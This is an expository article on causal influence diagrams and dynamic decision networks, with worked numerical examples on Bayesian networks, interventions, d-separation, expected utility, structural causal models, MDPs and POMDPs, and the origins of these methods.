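# Causal influence diagrams and dynamic decision networks as models of agents and their environments

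## Graphs, probabilities and interventions

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It has a node for each decision, each quantity the decision-maker wants to maximize, and each other relevant variable. The arrows represent cause and effect, and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. A dynamic decision network repeats such a graph at each time step, so it can represent an agent (a person, firm, robot or program) that observes, acts and collects rewards over time. One can often work out from the arrows alone which information is useful to an agent and which parts of its environment it has a reason to influence.

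Causal influence diagrams and dynamic decision networks both descend from the influence diagram, which decision analysts devised in the 1970s. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, recommend it as a description that computers can process and people without mathematical training can follow. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, it was first used in 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. That model had too many scenarios for a decision tree, the older method, which gives every sequence of events and choices its own branch. Howard and Matheson's paper circulated as a technical report from 1981 but, as Horvitz recounts in *From the Guest Editor* (2005), did not appear in a journal until 2005.

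### Directed acyclic graphs and Bayesian networks

A directed graph consists of nodes and arrows between them. It is acyclic if following the arrows from a node never leads back to that node. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. The descendants of A are all the nodes reachable from A by following arrows, and A is an ancestor of each of them.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which affects whether a security company calls. The graph has four nodes and three arrows: burglary → alarm, earthquake → alarm, and alarm → call. Burglary and earthquake are the parents of alarm, and call is a descendant of all the others.

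Each node stands for a random variable, and the four variables together have a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values. The chain rule of probability breaks any joint distribution into a product in which each variable depends on all those before it:

P(b, e, a, c) = P(b) · P(e | b) · P(a | b, e) · P(c | b, e, a)

The graph allows a shorter product, because each variable needs to depend only on its parents:

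P(b, e, a, c) = P(b) · P(e) · P(a | b, e) · P(c | a)

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph together with a distribution that factorises in this way. For variables x₁ to xₙ, with paᵢ for the values of the parents of xᵢ, the general formula is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

Suppose that burglary and earthquake each have probability 0.1, that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them happens, and that the company calls nine times in ten when the alarm rings and never otherwise. The probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm and a call is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.081. A full table for four yes-or-no variables needs 15 separate numbers, while the factorised form needs 8. With ten such variables, the full table needs 1,023 numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 80.

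The saving comes from the arrows that the graph leaves out. Howard and Matheson point out that any joint distribution of two variables x and y fits a graph with a single arrow between them, whereas leaving out the arrow means assuming that they are independent. Adding an arrow therefore never introduces an error, provided it creates no loop, but deleting one can.

An arrow in a Bayesian network does not have to stand for a cause. The chain rule can factor a joint distribution in any order, so x → y and y → x can represent exactly the same distributions. In the original influence diagrams, the direction of an arrow between two uncertain quantities was partly a matter of convenience. A causal graph is stricter. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, an outside intervention on a node affects its descendants but not its ancestors. This adds a distinction between finding out that something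 happened and making it happen.

### Conditioning and intervening

People who visit a doctor are more likely than others to be ill, but avoiding the doctor doesn't make anyone healthier. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) takes this example from Pearl. In a made-up numerical version, the graph is illness → visit, and one person in five is ill. This week, 80% of ill people and 10% of well people visit a doctor.

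Conditioning means restricting attention to the cases in which something was observed. The ill visitors make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the population and the healthy visitors 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so

P(ill | visit) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3

If someone sends the entire population to the doctor, illness no longer affects who goes. In the graph, this intervention, written do(visit), cuts the arrow into *visit* and fixes that node at "yes". Nothing else changes, so P(ill | do(visit)) = 0.2, the same as before.

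The general recipe is to take the product formula and strike out one factor. For an intervention do(X = x),

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all nodes except X,

for every combination of values in which X equals x, and zero for the rest. The factor that described how X normally responds to its parents disappears, and all the other factors stay as they were. (Structural causal models, which replace each conditional probability with a function and a random disturbance, support finer questions about what would have happened in a particular case.)

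The direction of the arrow now matters. A graph with visit → illness reproduces the original population exactly if P(visit) = 0.24, P(ill | visit) = 2/3 and P(ill | no visit) = 1/19. On that graph, however, sending everyone to the doctor would make two thirds of them ill. Both graphs fit records of who visited and who was ill equally well, no matter how many records are gathered, so choosing between the graphs requires something else, such as an experiment or knowledge of how doctors and illnesses work.

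If the visit can help an ill person recover, the graph needs a third node, *well next week*, with arrows from both illness and visit. An ill person is well next week with probability 0.6 if they see a doctor and 0.3 if they don't. For a healthy person, the probability is 0.9 whether or not they see a doctor.

| | Probability of being well next week, among people who did this by themselves | Probability of being well next week, if everyone had to do this |
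|---|---|---|
| Visit | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| No visit | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The left-hand column comes from conditioning. Two thirds of the visitors are ill, which gives 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.70, whereas hardly anyone who stayed at home is ill. The right-hand column comes from intervening, which leaves one person in five ill whether or not they visit the doctor. This gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84 with a visit and 0.78 without. People who used the left-hand column to decide whether to visit a doctor would stay at home.

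Illness distorts the comparison because it is a common cause of the visit and of next week's health. A common cause that the observer cannot see is called a confounder. If the observer can see who is ill, they can remove the distortion by considering ill and healthy people separately. Among ill people, the chance of being well next week after a visit is 0.6 whether they went by choice or under orders. Schulte and Poupart prove more generally that if the values of all the parents of X are held fixed, conditioning on X = x and intervening to set X = x give the same probabilities for everything else.

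In their own numerical example, a player shoots if and only if he is healthy and close to the goal, and a shot goes in if and only if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is unfit. Each of these three conditions has probability 1/2. A coach who cannot observe the player's health, but sees him shoot from close to the goal, can infer that he is healthy. Only the goalkeeper's fitness is then uncertain, so the chance of a goal is 1/2. If the coach orders a shot from the same position, the shot is no longer evidence of health, and the chance drops to 1/4. The player knows his own health, so when he is healthy he gets 1/2 by either calculation.

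### Chains, forks and colliders

Two variables are independent given a third if, once one knows the third, learning either of the two does not change the probabilities of the other. Checking this by arithmetic requires the whole distribution. A test called d-separation checks it from the graph by examining each path between the two nodes, including paths that run against the arrows. Neighbouring nodes on such a path can be arranged in three ways.

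In the **chain** burglary → alarm → call, the figures above imply that the company calls with probability 0.9 after a burglary and 0.09 without one, so burglary and call are dependent. Once we know that the alarm rang, the probability of a call is 0.9 whether or not there was a burglary, so knowing the middle node blocks the path.

In the **fork** visit ← illness → absence from work, illness causes both doctor visits and absence. Suppose ill people miss work with probability 0.5 and healthy people with probability 0.05. Among people who visited a doctor, 35% were absent, compared with about 7% of the rest, even though neither visits nor absence causes the other. Among ill people alone, 50% were absent whether or not they visited a doctor, because here too the middle node blocks the path once its value is known.

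In a **collider**, such as burglary → alarm ← earthquake, the rule reverses. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, and the path between them is blocked as long as nobody knows about the alarm. Once we learn that the alarm rang, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1, because the earthquake explains the alarm. If we learn that there was no earthquake, a burglary is certain. Knowing about the alarm therefore makes the two causes dependent. A call from the security company also makes them dependent, because it is evidence that the alarm rang.

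*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives the full definition. For sets of nodes J, K and L, where the values of L are known, a path between J and K is active if every collider on it is in L or has a descendant in L, and every other node on it is outside L. If no path is active, L d-separates J from K.

Two nodes are connected if at least one path between them is active. Suppose that C causes both A and B, that A and B both cause D, and that D causes E. Conditioning on C blocks the fork A ← C → B, and the collider at D blocks the other path, so C d-separates A from B. Conditioning on E as well opens the path through D, so extra information can create a dependence as well as remove one.

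D-separation depends only on the graph's arrows, so one can check it before specifying any probabilities. A theorem links it to probability. If L d-separates J from K, J and K are independent given L in every distribution that factorises along the graph. If L does not d-separate them, at least one such distribution makes them dependent given L. Geiger and colleagues conclude that no test that uses only the graph could find more independences, and *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013) shows that this remains true when every variable has only finitely many values.

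Separation in the graph guarantees that two variables are independent, but connected variables may be independent too. In the doctor example, if a visit raised an ill person's chance of being well next week to 81/95 (about 0.85) instead of 0.6, visitors and non-visitors would be well next week at exactly the same rate, about 87%. The benefit of treatment would offset the fact that visitors are sicker to begin with. Visit and recovery would then be statistically independent in the population, even though an arrow joins them and a visit helps ill people considerably. This requires finely balanced probabilities, but the graph alone cannot rule it out.

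The test also takes little computation. Geiger and colleagues describe an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. They also report a method by Lauritzen and colleagues that is easy to do by hand. It keeps only the nodes in J, K and L and their ancestors, draws a line between any two parents of the same child, erases the arrowheads, and checks whether every remaining route from J to K passes through L.

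In one application, close to the concerns of decision analysis, Geiger and colleagues use d-separation to identify which probabilities an analyst needs to ask experts for. They give each node an extra parent that stands for its table of probabilities. If the known facts d-separate that parent from the variable in question, the table cannot affect the variable's probability given those facts. For instance, an analyst can find the overall probability of an alarm without asking how reliably the security company calls.

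### Expected utility

A decision problem needs, besides probabilities, a measure of how good each outcome is. This is its utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. The expected utility of an option d is the average utility of its possible outcomes o, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the decision-maker takes that option:

EU(d) = ∑ₒ P(o | do(d)) · U(o)

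The best choice is any option with the highest expected utility. When a problem has more than one source of utility, Everitt and colleagues maximise the expected value of their sum.

Suppose that a manager can send an employee to the doctor without knowing whether he is ill. If the employee is well next week, the manager gains 100 points, and a visit subtracts 4. The manager should send him, because the expected value is 0.84 × 100 − 4 = 80 points with a visit and 78 without one. If the manager used conditional probabilities instead of interventional ones, the calculation would give 66 points with a visit and about 87 without one, which would lead to the wrong choice. Causal decision theory is based on the principle that one should judge an action by its effects, not by what it is correlated with.

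If the manager can first find out whether the employee is ill, the manager can choose separately for each case. For an ill employee, a visit is worth 56 points and no visit is worth 30. For a healthy employee, a visit is worth 86 points and no visit is worth 90. The best rule is to send the employee only if he is ill, which has an expected utility of 0.2 × 56 + 0.8 × 90 = 83.2 points.

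## Causal influence diagrams: nodes, arrows and policies

A causal influence diagram (CID) of the manager's problem has four nodes of three types. Chance nodes are facts about the world that the agent does not choose, here the employee's illness and his health next week. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, here the visit. Utility nodes are the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise, so their values must be numbers. The only utility node here is the manager's points. Diagrams usually show chance nodes as circles or ovals, decision nodes as rectangles, and utility nodes as diamonds or octagons.

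Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a CID in *Agent Incentives* as a directed acyclic graph with these three types of node, in which utility nodes have no children. They call chance nodes "structure nodes".

An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. The arrow from *visit* to *well next week*, for example, means that seeing a doctor can directly affect the employee's health. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when choosing. The diagram has an arrow from *illness* to *visit* only if the manager can find out whether the employee is ill before deciding. The link does not determine whether or how the manager reacts to the information.

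An agent cannot observe the effects of a decision before making it. A link from *well next week* to *visit* would create a loop, which the definition forbids.

Agents often have to rely on indirect evidence. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the person's fitness as its utility. The best recommendation depends on how active the person is, but the program receives only a step count from a fitness tracker. The arrows are activity → step count → recommendation → fitness, and activity → fitness. Activity is a latent state because it has no arrow into the decision.

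### Policies

A model based on a CID has a probability table for every chance and utility node, but none for the decisions. A policy fills this gap by giving the probability of each choice for every combination of observed values. If the manager can see whether the employee is ill, a policy π gives the joint distribution

P(illness, visit, well | π) = P(illness) · π(visit | illness) · P(well | illness, visit)

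The value of a policy is the expected sum of the utility nodes U when the agent follows it:

V(π) = E[∑ U | π]

An optimal policy has the highest value. A manager who sees whether the employee is ill has four policies that involve no randomness:

| Policy | Points if the employee is ill | Points if he is healthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send him | 56 | 86 | 80 |
| Never send him | 30 | 90 | 78 |
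| Send him only if he is ill | 56 | 90 | 83.2 |
| Send him only if he is healthy | 30 | 86 | 74.8 |

The manager could also randomise, for instance by always sending ill employees and tossing a coin for healthy ones. That policy is worth 81.6 points, the average of the first and third rows. With a single decision, randomising cannot beat the best policy in such a table, because its value is an average of the values in the table.

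### Structural causal models

Probability tables are enough to predict what a policy will do on average. They can't always answer questions about a particular case, such as whether an employee who recovered after a visit would have recovered without it. A structural causal model (SCM) can answer these questions. It gives each variable V in the graph a function and a noise variable:

V = f(parents of V, noise of V)

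The noise variables represent everything the model leaves out. They are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness, so their values determine every other variable. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x. A soft intervention replaces that function with a different function of the same inputs.

The functions contain more information than the tables. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn. In a version of this example, 90% of lawns are healthy if someone waters them and 10% if nobody does. One model with these numbers has two kinds of lawn: 90% are healthy only with water, and 10% are healthy only without it. Another has three kinds: 80% are healthy only with water, 10% are healthy regardless, and 10% are unhealthy regardless. The sprinkler ruins one lawn in ten in the first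 model and none in the second. No experiment on the sprinkler can distinguish the models, because nobody can both water a lawn and leave it dry.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM) is an SCM in which the decisions have no functions yet. *Agent Incentives* defines it as a CID in which each variable has finitely many possible values, together with one noise variable for each node, a function for each node except the decisions, and a probability distribution that makes the noise variables independent. A policy is a function from the observed values and the decision's own noise variable, which allows the agent to randomise, to a choice. Adding a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM, so the usual rules for interventions apply.

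Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002 as the "functional influence diagram". They renamed it to match the more common term SCM, and consider his version an informal precursor of theirs.

Dawid himself came to prefer models without such functions. Dawid (2014) argues that causal reasoning needs only a small extension of standard statistics, and that this is easier to understand than adding deterministic functions. In these diagrams, a square node can represent the regime, meaning whether people decide for themselves whether to visit the doctor or someone else decides for them. An arrow from the regime to *visit*, with none to *illness* or *well next week*, means that the regime affects health only by changing who goes. This is enough to calculate the effects of sending everyone to the doctor, but not what would have happened to one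 employee if he had stayed at home.

### Potential responses and nested counterfactuals

*Agent Incentives* illustrates these finer questions with a system that recommends posts. The system chooses political or apolitical posts (D). The posts affect the user's opinion (O), and both affect the number of clicks (U), so the arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that political posts agitate 60% of users and leave the other 40% calm, and that apolitical posts leave everyone calm. An agitated user clicks on three political posts and a calm user on one. Everyone clicks on two apolitical posts. Political posts get an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 clicks per user and apolitical posts get 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows political posts.

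The potential response O_d is the opinion that a user would have if the system showed posts d. The noise variable for O represents whether political posts agitate the user, and it stays the same when the posts change. For a user who is agitated after seeing political posts, O_apolitical is therefore "calm".

A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another. For example, U_{O_d} is the number of clicks there would be if the system showed the posts it actually chose but the user had the opinion that posts d would have produced. If the system actually shows political posts and d is "apolitical", every user is calm and clicks on one political post, so the average falls from 2.2 clicks to 1.

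The 1.2 clicks of difference come entirely from the effect of the posts on users' opinions. If opinions never changed, apolitical posts would win by two clicks to one. Political posts are the better choice here only because they agitate people. (The definition of an instrumental control incentive, which comes later, uses this comparison.)

This calculation combines seeing political posts with having the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, and no single user experiences both. Carey notes that statisticians have criticised such "cross-world" quantities because estimating them requires assumptions that no experiment could test. The criticism is strongest when a model's functions are guesses about human psychology, and weaker when they describe a computer program, because the program's designer can often read them from the code.

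### Influence diagrams that are not causal

An ordinary influence diagram can predict the effects of a policy, but its arrows need not all represent causes. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013, first presented in 1994), Heckerman and Shachter describe how analysts draw one. The analyst puts the chance variables in some order, then draws arrows to each one from the decisions and earlier variables that its probabilities depend on. The arrows therefore represent dependence, which can differ from causation in two ways.

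The diagram can lack an arrow between two variables even when one affects the other. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin. The chance of winning is 1/2 whether the person bets on heads or tails, so a diagram with only the nodes *bet* and *win* needs no arrow. On any particular toss, though, changing the bet would change whether the person wins.

The diagram can also have an arrow where there is no causal effect. In another of their examples, smoking and genotype affect lung cancer, while diet and genotype affect the health of the heart. If the analyst leaves out genotype, lung cancer becomes evidence about the heart, so the diagram needs an arrow between them. It also needs an arrow from smoking to the heart, even though smoking is assumed to have no effect on the heart. This is because lung cancer is a collider between smoking and genotype, so among people with lung cancer, whether someone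 smokes is evidence about their genes and therefore about their heart.

Heckerman and Shachter fix the first problem by requiring that a different decision not change a chance node if all the node's parents keep the same values. In symbols, every chance node x must belong to F(D | Pa(x)), where Pa(x) is the set of parents of x, and F(D | C), the conditional fixed set, contains the variables that the decisions D cannot change while the variables C stay the same. The coin diagram violates this condition because *win* has no parents and the bet changes it. Adding the arrow *bet* → *win* fixes this.

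Heckerman and Shachter call an influence diagram that meets this condition a causal influence diagram, so their definition is weaker than the one in *Agent Incentives*. They prove that, in such a diagram, if every directed path from a decision to x passes through C, the decisions cannot change x while C stays the same. Missing arrows are therefore reliable, but superfluous arrows can remain, and the condition allows arrows in either direction between variables that no decision affects.

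They chose this weak condition because they define causes relative to the available decisions. If someone can choose only whether to smoke and what to eat, genotype is not a cause of anything by their definition, because no choice changes it. If gene therapy becomes possible, smoking and genotype together become causes of lung cancer. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman (2013) argues that this definition lets people reason about the causes that matter to a decision without finding a causal explanation for every dependence.

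The alternative is to start from interventions, as Pearl does. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, object that recognising a clean intervention already requires causal knowledge. Giving someone a large sum of stolen money makes him wealthy, but if he knows it was stolen, that knowledge may also affect his happiness directly, and the gift would then be a poor test of whether wealth makes him happy. Their objection is a good reason to ask for precise claims about interventions, but it doesn't make the weaker diagrams adequate for every purpose.

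For counterfactuals, Heckerman and Shachter use Howard canonical form, named after the decision analyst Ronald Howard. In this form, every chance node downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents, and the uncertainty moves into new nodes that the decisions can't affect. For smoking and lung cancer, the new node has four values: the person gets cancer only if they smoke, only if they don't, in both cases, or in neither. If a variable has r values and its decision-dependent parents have q combinations of values, the new node needs rᵠ values, so the number of probabilities to estimate can grow very quickly.

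A SCIM does much the same with its noise variables, but for every chance node. According to *Agent Incentives*, Howard canonical form supports counterfactuals only downstream of decisions, so it can't show whether a decision would respond to a change in something upstream. One way to remove this limitation, described in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013), is to give every variable in a causal network a decision that can set it.

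### Same behaviour, different causes

An appendix to *Agent Incentives* presents two diagrams that produce the same distribution under every policy and both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's condition, but lead to different conclusions about control. Only the first has an arrow from a chance node X to the utility U. The following numbers are invented to fit this pattern.

A tenant can turn a heater off (0) or on (1). The room's warmth can be 0, 1 or 2, and normally equals the heater's setting. In the first diagram, heater → warmth → comfort, the tenant's comfort equals the warmth. In the second, heater → warmth and heater → comfort, the comfort equals the heater's setting. In both diagrams, warmth and comfort equal whichever setting the tenant chooses, so the best policy is to turn the heater on.

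| | Heater → warmth → comfort | Warmth ← heater → comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with the heater on | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort with the heater on, if something else sets the warmth to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Comfort with the heater on, but the warmth as it would be with the heater off | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows that the tenant would gain from controlling the warmth directly in the first diagram but not in the second. This gain is called the value of control. The third row, a nested counterfactual, shows that the heater improves comfort through warmth in the first diagram but not in the second. If warmth does affect comfort, the second diagram gives the wrong answer to both questions, even though it always leads to the right action.

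In another pair in the appendix, an arrow upstream of the decision points the wrong way. A thermometer always matches the weather, and an agent sees the thermometer and earns a point for reporting its reading correctly. Reversing the arrow weather → reading leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the reversal satisfies Heckerman and Shachter's condition because the agent affects neither variable. But an outside change to the weather changes the reading, and therefore the report, only if the arrow points the correct way.

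Someone who only wants to choose well can use either member of each pair. Everitt and colleagues note that their results about the value of information, the gain from observing something before deciding, also hold for non-causal influence diagrams. But questions about what an agent responds to or controls need a fully causal diagram, which is what *causal influence diagram* means from here on.

### Choosing and splitting utility nodes

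Utility nodes represent what the agent optimises. The designers of the recommendation system may not want it to change users' opinions, but if they train it only to maximise clicks, *clicks* is the utility node and *opinion* is a chance node.

The same total utility can often be drawn in several ways. The manager's points can be one node with arrows from *visit* and *well next week*, or they can be split into two nodes. A health node, with an arrow from *well next week*, is worth 100 if the employee is well, and a penalty node, with an arrow from *visit*, is worth −4 if the employee sees the doctor. Both diagrams give the same total for each outcome, so each policy has the same value in both. The split diagram is more informative because it shows that the penalty for a visit doesn't depend on whether the employee is well next week. If the manager lost points for a visit only when the employee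 turned out to be well, the penalty node would need both arrows.

Many definitions require a utility node to be a deterministic function of its parents and to have no children. Everitt and colleagues (2019) drop both requirements because these make some problems awkward to draw, including some in which an agent collects rewards repeatedly.

Modellers usually decide by judgement how to split the utility. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a method that derives the split from a causal graph and a utility function. It starts from the conditional utility of x given y, the amount that x adds once y is already given:

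u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

In the manager's problem, a visit followed by good health is worth 96 points and good health alone is worth 100, so the conditional utility of the visit is −4.

In a Bayesian network, a variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. Vassend proposes a reversed condition for utility, in which a variable's conditional utility, once its children are given, does not depend on any other variable except possibly its ancestors. His main example is an antibiotic that can relieve symptoms but also cause an adverse reaction, especially in patients with a certain risk factor. Once a doctor knows whether the symptoms eased and whether the patient had a reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the value of having given the drug. It still matters when the doctor decides whether to give the drug, because it changes the probability of a reaction.

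If the condition holds, the total utility is a sum with one term for each variable:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∑ᵢ u(xᵢ | children of xᵢ)

The canonical influence diagram includes a utility node for each variable whose term is not always zero, with arrows to that node from the variable and its children. In the antibiotic example, these variables are symptom relief, adverse reaction, length of hospital stay and the patient's welfare. The drug has no utility node because it matters only through its effects.

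For the manager, the method produces a health node and a cost node, as before, but it also draws an arrow to the cost node from *well next week*, a child of *visit*. That arrow is unnecessary because the visit costs 4 points whatever the value of *well next week*, so the canonical diagram is not always the smallest one.

Writing utility as a sum can also reduce the number of values that must be specified. A full utility function over ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 values, but the separate terms need at most 80 if each variable has at most two children.

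The method depends on several assumptions. The causal graph must include every common effect of any two of its variables, a requirement that Vassend calls value sufficiency. If orange juice and a medicine together cause a nasty side effect, for example, a graph without the side effect would wrongly make their values independent. Vassend then derives the condition from three further assumptions about utility:

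- **Child mediation:** once a variable's immediate effects are given, its more distant effects do not change its conditional utility.
- **Modularity:** an intervention does not change the utilities of any part of the graph whose arrows it leaves intact.
- **The causal decision theory property:** once all the effects of an intervention are given, things it does not affect make no difference to its conditional utility.

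These assumptions are plausible for many medical and economic decisions, but they are demanding as a general account of what people may reasonably want. A collector might value two paintings more as a pair than separately, even though neither painting affects the other. This preference satisfies the condition only if the graph contains a common effect, such as the pleasure of seeing them side by side. Adding such a node is often reasonable, but if modellers can always do so, the condition rules out very little. Vassend claims only that his assumptions are sufficient for the condition, and leaves graphs with loops and uncertainty about the correct graph to future work.

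## Dynamic decision networks: the same graph repeated over time

The manager in the earlier examples makes one decision. In practice, the employee may fall ill or recover from week to week, so the manager faces a similar choice every week. Each visit also affects the employee's health at the start of the next week. A dynamic decision network (DDN), also called a dynamic influence diagram, can represent this series of choices.

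### Building the network

The graph for a single time step is called a time slice. Suppose the manager can't tell directly whether the employee is ill, but can hear whether he coughs. The slice for week t has four nodes: the employee's health Sₜ (a latent state), the cough Oₜ, the decision about a visit Aₜ, and the week's points Rₜ.

Four arrows connect these nodes. Health affects the cough (Sₜ → Oₜ), the manager hears the cough before deciding (Oₜ → Aₜ), and the points depend on health and the visit (Sₜ → Rₜ and Aₜ → Rₜ).

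Two more arrows (Sₜ → Sₜ₊₁ and Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁) lead to the next slice, because next week's health depends on this week's health and on the visit. The node *well next week* from the one-off problem is now the state of the next slice. Unrolling the network means repeating this pattern for as many steps as the problem lasts. A three-week network has 12 nodes and 16 arrows.

*Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Cunha, Ramôa and colleagues, 2025) matches each part of a decision process to a node's probability table. In the manager's problem, the tables are as follows.

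| Node | Parents | What its table contains | Manager's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | None | Initial belief | The employee is ill with probability 0.2 |
| Later states | Previous state and action | Transition model | An ill employee is well next week with probability 0.6 after a visit and 0.3 without one; for a healthy employee it is 0.9 |
| Observation | Current state | Sensor model | An ill employee coughs with probability 0.8, a healthy one with probability 0.1 |
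| Reward | Current state and action | Reward model | 100 points if the employee is well, minus 4 for a visit |
| Action | Whatever the agent knows | Policy | The manager's choice |

The product formula for Bayesian networks then gives the joint distribution over T steps:

P(s, o, a, r) = P(s₁) · ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ P(oₜ | sₜ) π(aₜ | oₜ) P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) · ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose the manager sends the employee to the doctor exactly when he coughs. The probability that he is ill and coughs in week 1, goes to the doctor, and is well without a cough in week 2 is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0864. (The reward factor is 1, because health and the visit determine the points.)

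If the tables are the same at every step, a drawing of two consecutive slices describes the whole network. The manager's initial, transition and sensor tables need only 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 numbers, however many weeks the problem lasts. Cunha and colleagues use a variant in which an observation depends on the previous action as well as the state, which suits a robot that chooses where to point its camera.

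In *Active Causal Structure Learning with Latent Variables*, De los Riscos and Corbacho (2024) define a DDN as a pair of networks, one for relations within a time step and one for transitions between steps. They note that DDNs usually cover a finite number of steps. The textbook chapter *Decision Processes* also allows an unbounded horizon, for processes that never stop. Total reward might then be infinite, so modellers often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of one point per step is worth 10 points.

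### Markov decision processes as graphs

If the manager can see the employee's health, the manager doesn't need the cough as evidence. Deleting Oₜ and drawing an arrow from Sₜ to Aₜ turns the network into a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of repeated decisions in a fully observed environment. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on earlier states and actions. If they do, as when a second week of illness is harder to recover from than the first, the modeller can restore the Markov property by adding the relevant history to the state.

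The Markov property makes it possible to solve the problem backwards. The value V of a state is the best expected total reward from that point on, and the value Q of an action in that state is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ ∑ₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The best action has the highest Q.

Suppose the manager decides in weeks 1 and 2, the employee's health still earns points in week 3, and there is no discounting. In week 3, a healthy employee is worth 100 points and an ill one 0. In week 2, an ill employee is worth 56 points with a visit and 30 without one, as in the one-off problem. A healthy employee earns 100 points that week and has a 90% chance of earning another 100, so he is worth 190 points without a visit. For an employee who is ill in week 1, the calculation is

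- visit: −4 + 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 56 = 132.4
- no visit: 0.3 × 190 + 0.7 × 56 = 96.2

The advantage of a visit has grown from 26 points to 36.2, because an employee who recovers by week 2 will probably still be well in week 3.

If the manager can only hear the cough, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The graph has the arrows Sₜ → Oₜ and Oₜ → Aₜ but no arrow from Sₜ to Aₜ, so a policy can't depend directly on the employee's health. Schulte and Poupart call a policy executable if its choice of action is independent of the latent state given past and present observations and past actions. "Send him if he coughs" is executable here, unlike "send him if he is ill", which depends on the latent state even when the observations and past actions are known.

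An unrolled DDN whose arrows all represent causes or available information is a large causal influence diagram with a decision in each slice. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue that every standard setting in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, already implicitly encodes a structural causal model. The graph makes that model's causal assumptions explicit.

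### States with several variables

The state of a realistic environment has many parts, and a single node for the whole state hides how those parts are related. A factored model gives each part its own node. Schulte and Poupart do this for the player from their earlier example, who has to be healthy and close to the goal to score. The state consists of the player's health, the goalkeeper's health and whether the player is close to the goal, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states.

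In their transition model, the health of the player and the goalkeeper never changes. After a shot, the player's team always loses its position near the goal. If the player doesn't shoot, the team keeps its position with probability 1/2. Once the team has lost that position, it never returns to it.

A full transition table over 8 states and 2 actions needs 16 × 7 = 112 numbers. In the factored graph, each person's health has only its own previous value as a parent, and closeness depends on previous closeness and the action, so the three tables need 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 numbers. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* (Boutilier and Poole, 1996) uses Bayesian networks to bring such savings to methods for solving POMDPs.

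As before, a healthy player close to the goal who shoots immediately scores with probability 1/2. Passing and shooting at the next opportunity is worth only 1/4, because the team loses its position half the time.

Which parts of the state are latent depends on the agent. A policy of shooting only when healthy is executable for the player but not for a coach who can't observe his health. (The difference also matters for learning from recorded games, where the player's health can be a confounder.)

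### Origins

One line of research that led to DDNs concerned predicting whether a fact still holds, such as whether a light switched on an hour ago is still on. According to the abstract of *A model for reasoning about persistence and causation*, an agent without perfect knowledge may have to believe that a fact will persist indefinitely because it can't infer with certainty that anything has ended it. In the technical report version, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) describe a model that combines knowledge of causes and effects with knowledge of how facts tend to persist over time. They encode it as a probabilistic network in which a fact's value at one moment depends on its value a moment earlier and on events that could have changed it.

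In a companion article, *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (1989), the two also give an efficient procedure for calculating the probabilities of the possible consequences of a set of events. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) traces DDNs, which include decision nodes, to another 1989 paper by the same pair.

The original influence diagrams in decision analysis had exactly one utility node, according to *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super value nodes* (Luque and Díez, 2010). *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) introduced super value nodes, which combine the utilities of their parents, for instance by adding them. The graph can then show that the total utility consists of separate parts, and dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision, can use this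 structure.

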